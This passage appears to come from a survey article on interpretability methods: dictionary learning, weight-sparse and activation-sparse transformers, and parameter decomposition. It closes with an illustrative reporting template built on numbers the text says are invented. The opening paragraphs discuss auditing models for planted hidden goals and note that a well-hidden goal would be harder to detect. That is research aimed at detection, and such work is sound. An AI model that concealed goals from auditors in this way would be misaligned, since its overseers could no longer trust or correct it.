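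These results are promising, but the test was easy in some ways. The researchers knew which answers showed the planted goals and trained the second dictionary on them, and anyone reading those answers could have noticed the goals. An auditor looking for an unknown, well-hidden goal would have neither advantage.

In Qwen without any planted goal, the second dictionary contained a group of features about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and law and order. Suppressing these features reduced refusals on a set of political prompts from 100% to 64%. On another set, the share of answers that emphasised law and order over individual rights fell from 100% to 42%. Answers on unrelated subjects hardly changed. These results show that Qwen differed from the other four models on these prompts, but they don't establish that Qwen was the one at fault. If all the models had the same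 hidden tendency, the shared features could capture it, and it would then be missing from the second dictionary.

### Models with fewer connections or active neurons

Another approach is to train models that are simple enough for an explanation to leave less out. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction loss. The circuits could still do the tasks when the researchers ablated the rest of the model, and the model did much worse when they ablated the circuits instead.

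Researchers used their explanation of one circuit to predict when the model would fail. The circuit judges how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over the text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, and similar ordinary models made the same ones. This successful prediction is better evidence than an ablation score because it tested the explanation on new inputs.

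Even these small circuits leave things out. In a circuit that closes quotation marks, the main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation uses nine. It covers only what those parts do for this task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

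Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the OpenAI researchers do not expect them to match the best models. The researchers have also had difficulty keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the number of active neurons instead. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP, but only eight can be active at a time. They looked for small circuits behind 15 predictions, and in 14 cases, 50 neurons or fewer (median 12) were enough to keep at least 95% of the probability the full model assigned to its answer. An ordinary model reached the same prediction loss with an eighth as many neurons.

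A circuit of 11 neurons explains why the model completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". The circuit alone kept 95% of the answer's probability. With the circuit removed, the model still kept 20%, so other neurons can partly replace it. The attention heads are not sparse, and these tests do not explain them.

The researchers know exactly which neurons this model uses, so they could also check an SAE's features against them. They trained an SAE on the output of a middle MLP. Its normalised error was 0.038, but the average cosine similarity between a real neuron's output direction and the closest SAE feature was only 0.465. An SAE can therefore leave very little unexplained and still divide up the computation differently from the model. A transcoder did better on both measures, with an error of 0.01 and a similarity of 0.709.

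### Splitting up the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, explain an existing model by splitting its weights into simple pieces. They write each weight matrix W as:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece reads from one direction, v, and writes to one direction, u. The last term, Δ, is what the pieces don't capture. A separate network estimates which pieces the model needs for each token. During training, the researchers weaken or remove Δ and the pieces judged unnecessary in many combinations, including ones chosen to change the output as much as possible, and penalise any change that results.

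Testing different combinations of omitted pieces matters because two pieces can cancel each other out. If one raises a score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so an ordinary faithfulness test would miss them. Removing only one would change the score by 3.

In a test on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, removing only Δ raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.72. Keeping only the pieces that the model seemed to need, about 205 per token out of roughly 10,000 in use, raised it to 2.94, a loss the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The explanation also failed when the search for damaging combinations ran longer. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 rounds of searching to 25 after 160.

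The method also leaves out the embedding matrix, which this model uses for both input and output. That matrix holds about 39 million of the model's 67 million parameters, so the method leaves more than half of the parameters undecomposed.

The table compares these approaches, along with the sparse attention that Draye and colleagues added to existing models.

| Approach | Model | What it explains | Cost |
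|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuits for simple coding tasks, about 16 times smaller than usual | 100–1,000 times as much computation |
| Sparse activations | Five layers, trained on children's stories | At least 95% of the answer's probability in 14 of 15 cases | Eight times as many MLP neurons for the same loss |
| Sparse attention | GPT-2 and OLMo-7B | Circuits with up to 100 times fewer connections; MLPs stay dense | Loss rises by about 0.02 and 0.04 |
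| Splitting up weights | Four layers, 67 million parameters | Predictions as good as after 12% of training, using only the needed pieces | Original model unchanged |

### A worked reporting template

The tests above can supply the evidence needed to meet proposed disclosure rules. The following template describes an imaginary study with invented numbers. The researchers trained an SAE at layer 20 of a 32-layer chat model and found 40 features that seem to make the model refuse harmful requests. They measured refusal as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure", which averaged 5.0 in the full model and 0 when they ablated everything at layer 20.

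| Omitted or unexplained part | Reason | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| First token, in SAE training and scoring | Its massive activations would dominate training | Dropping it reduces the dominant direction's share of variance from 97% to 3%; all tests keep its original activation |
| Chat template tokens, in SAE training | The training text was ordinary web pages | The SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained on ordinary words and 55% on template tokens |
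| SAEs at the other 31 layers | Cost of training | Not measured |
| Causes of attention patterns | Outside the study's question | Not measured; all heads run normally |
| SAE error | The features do not capture it | F is 0.85 with the error kept and 0.40 with it ablated; a probe for harmful requests has an AUROC of 0.90 on the error alone and 0.93 on the reconstruction |
| Other features at layer 20 | Small estimated effects | Completeness is 0.6; random patching limits the effect of any one missed feature to 0.1, at 99% confidence |

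*Original claim: the model refuses harmful requests because of these 40 features.*

*Claim that survives: on the prompts tested, these 40 features contribute to refusal. Without the SAE error or the other features, they reproduce 40% of the refusal score. Without the 40 features, the model keeps 60% of it. The study does not show how earlier layers recognise harm, or whether the template tokens carry a signal that the SAE missed.*
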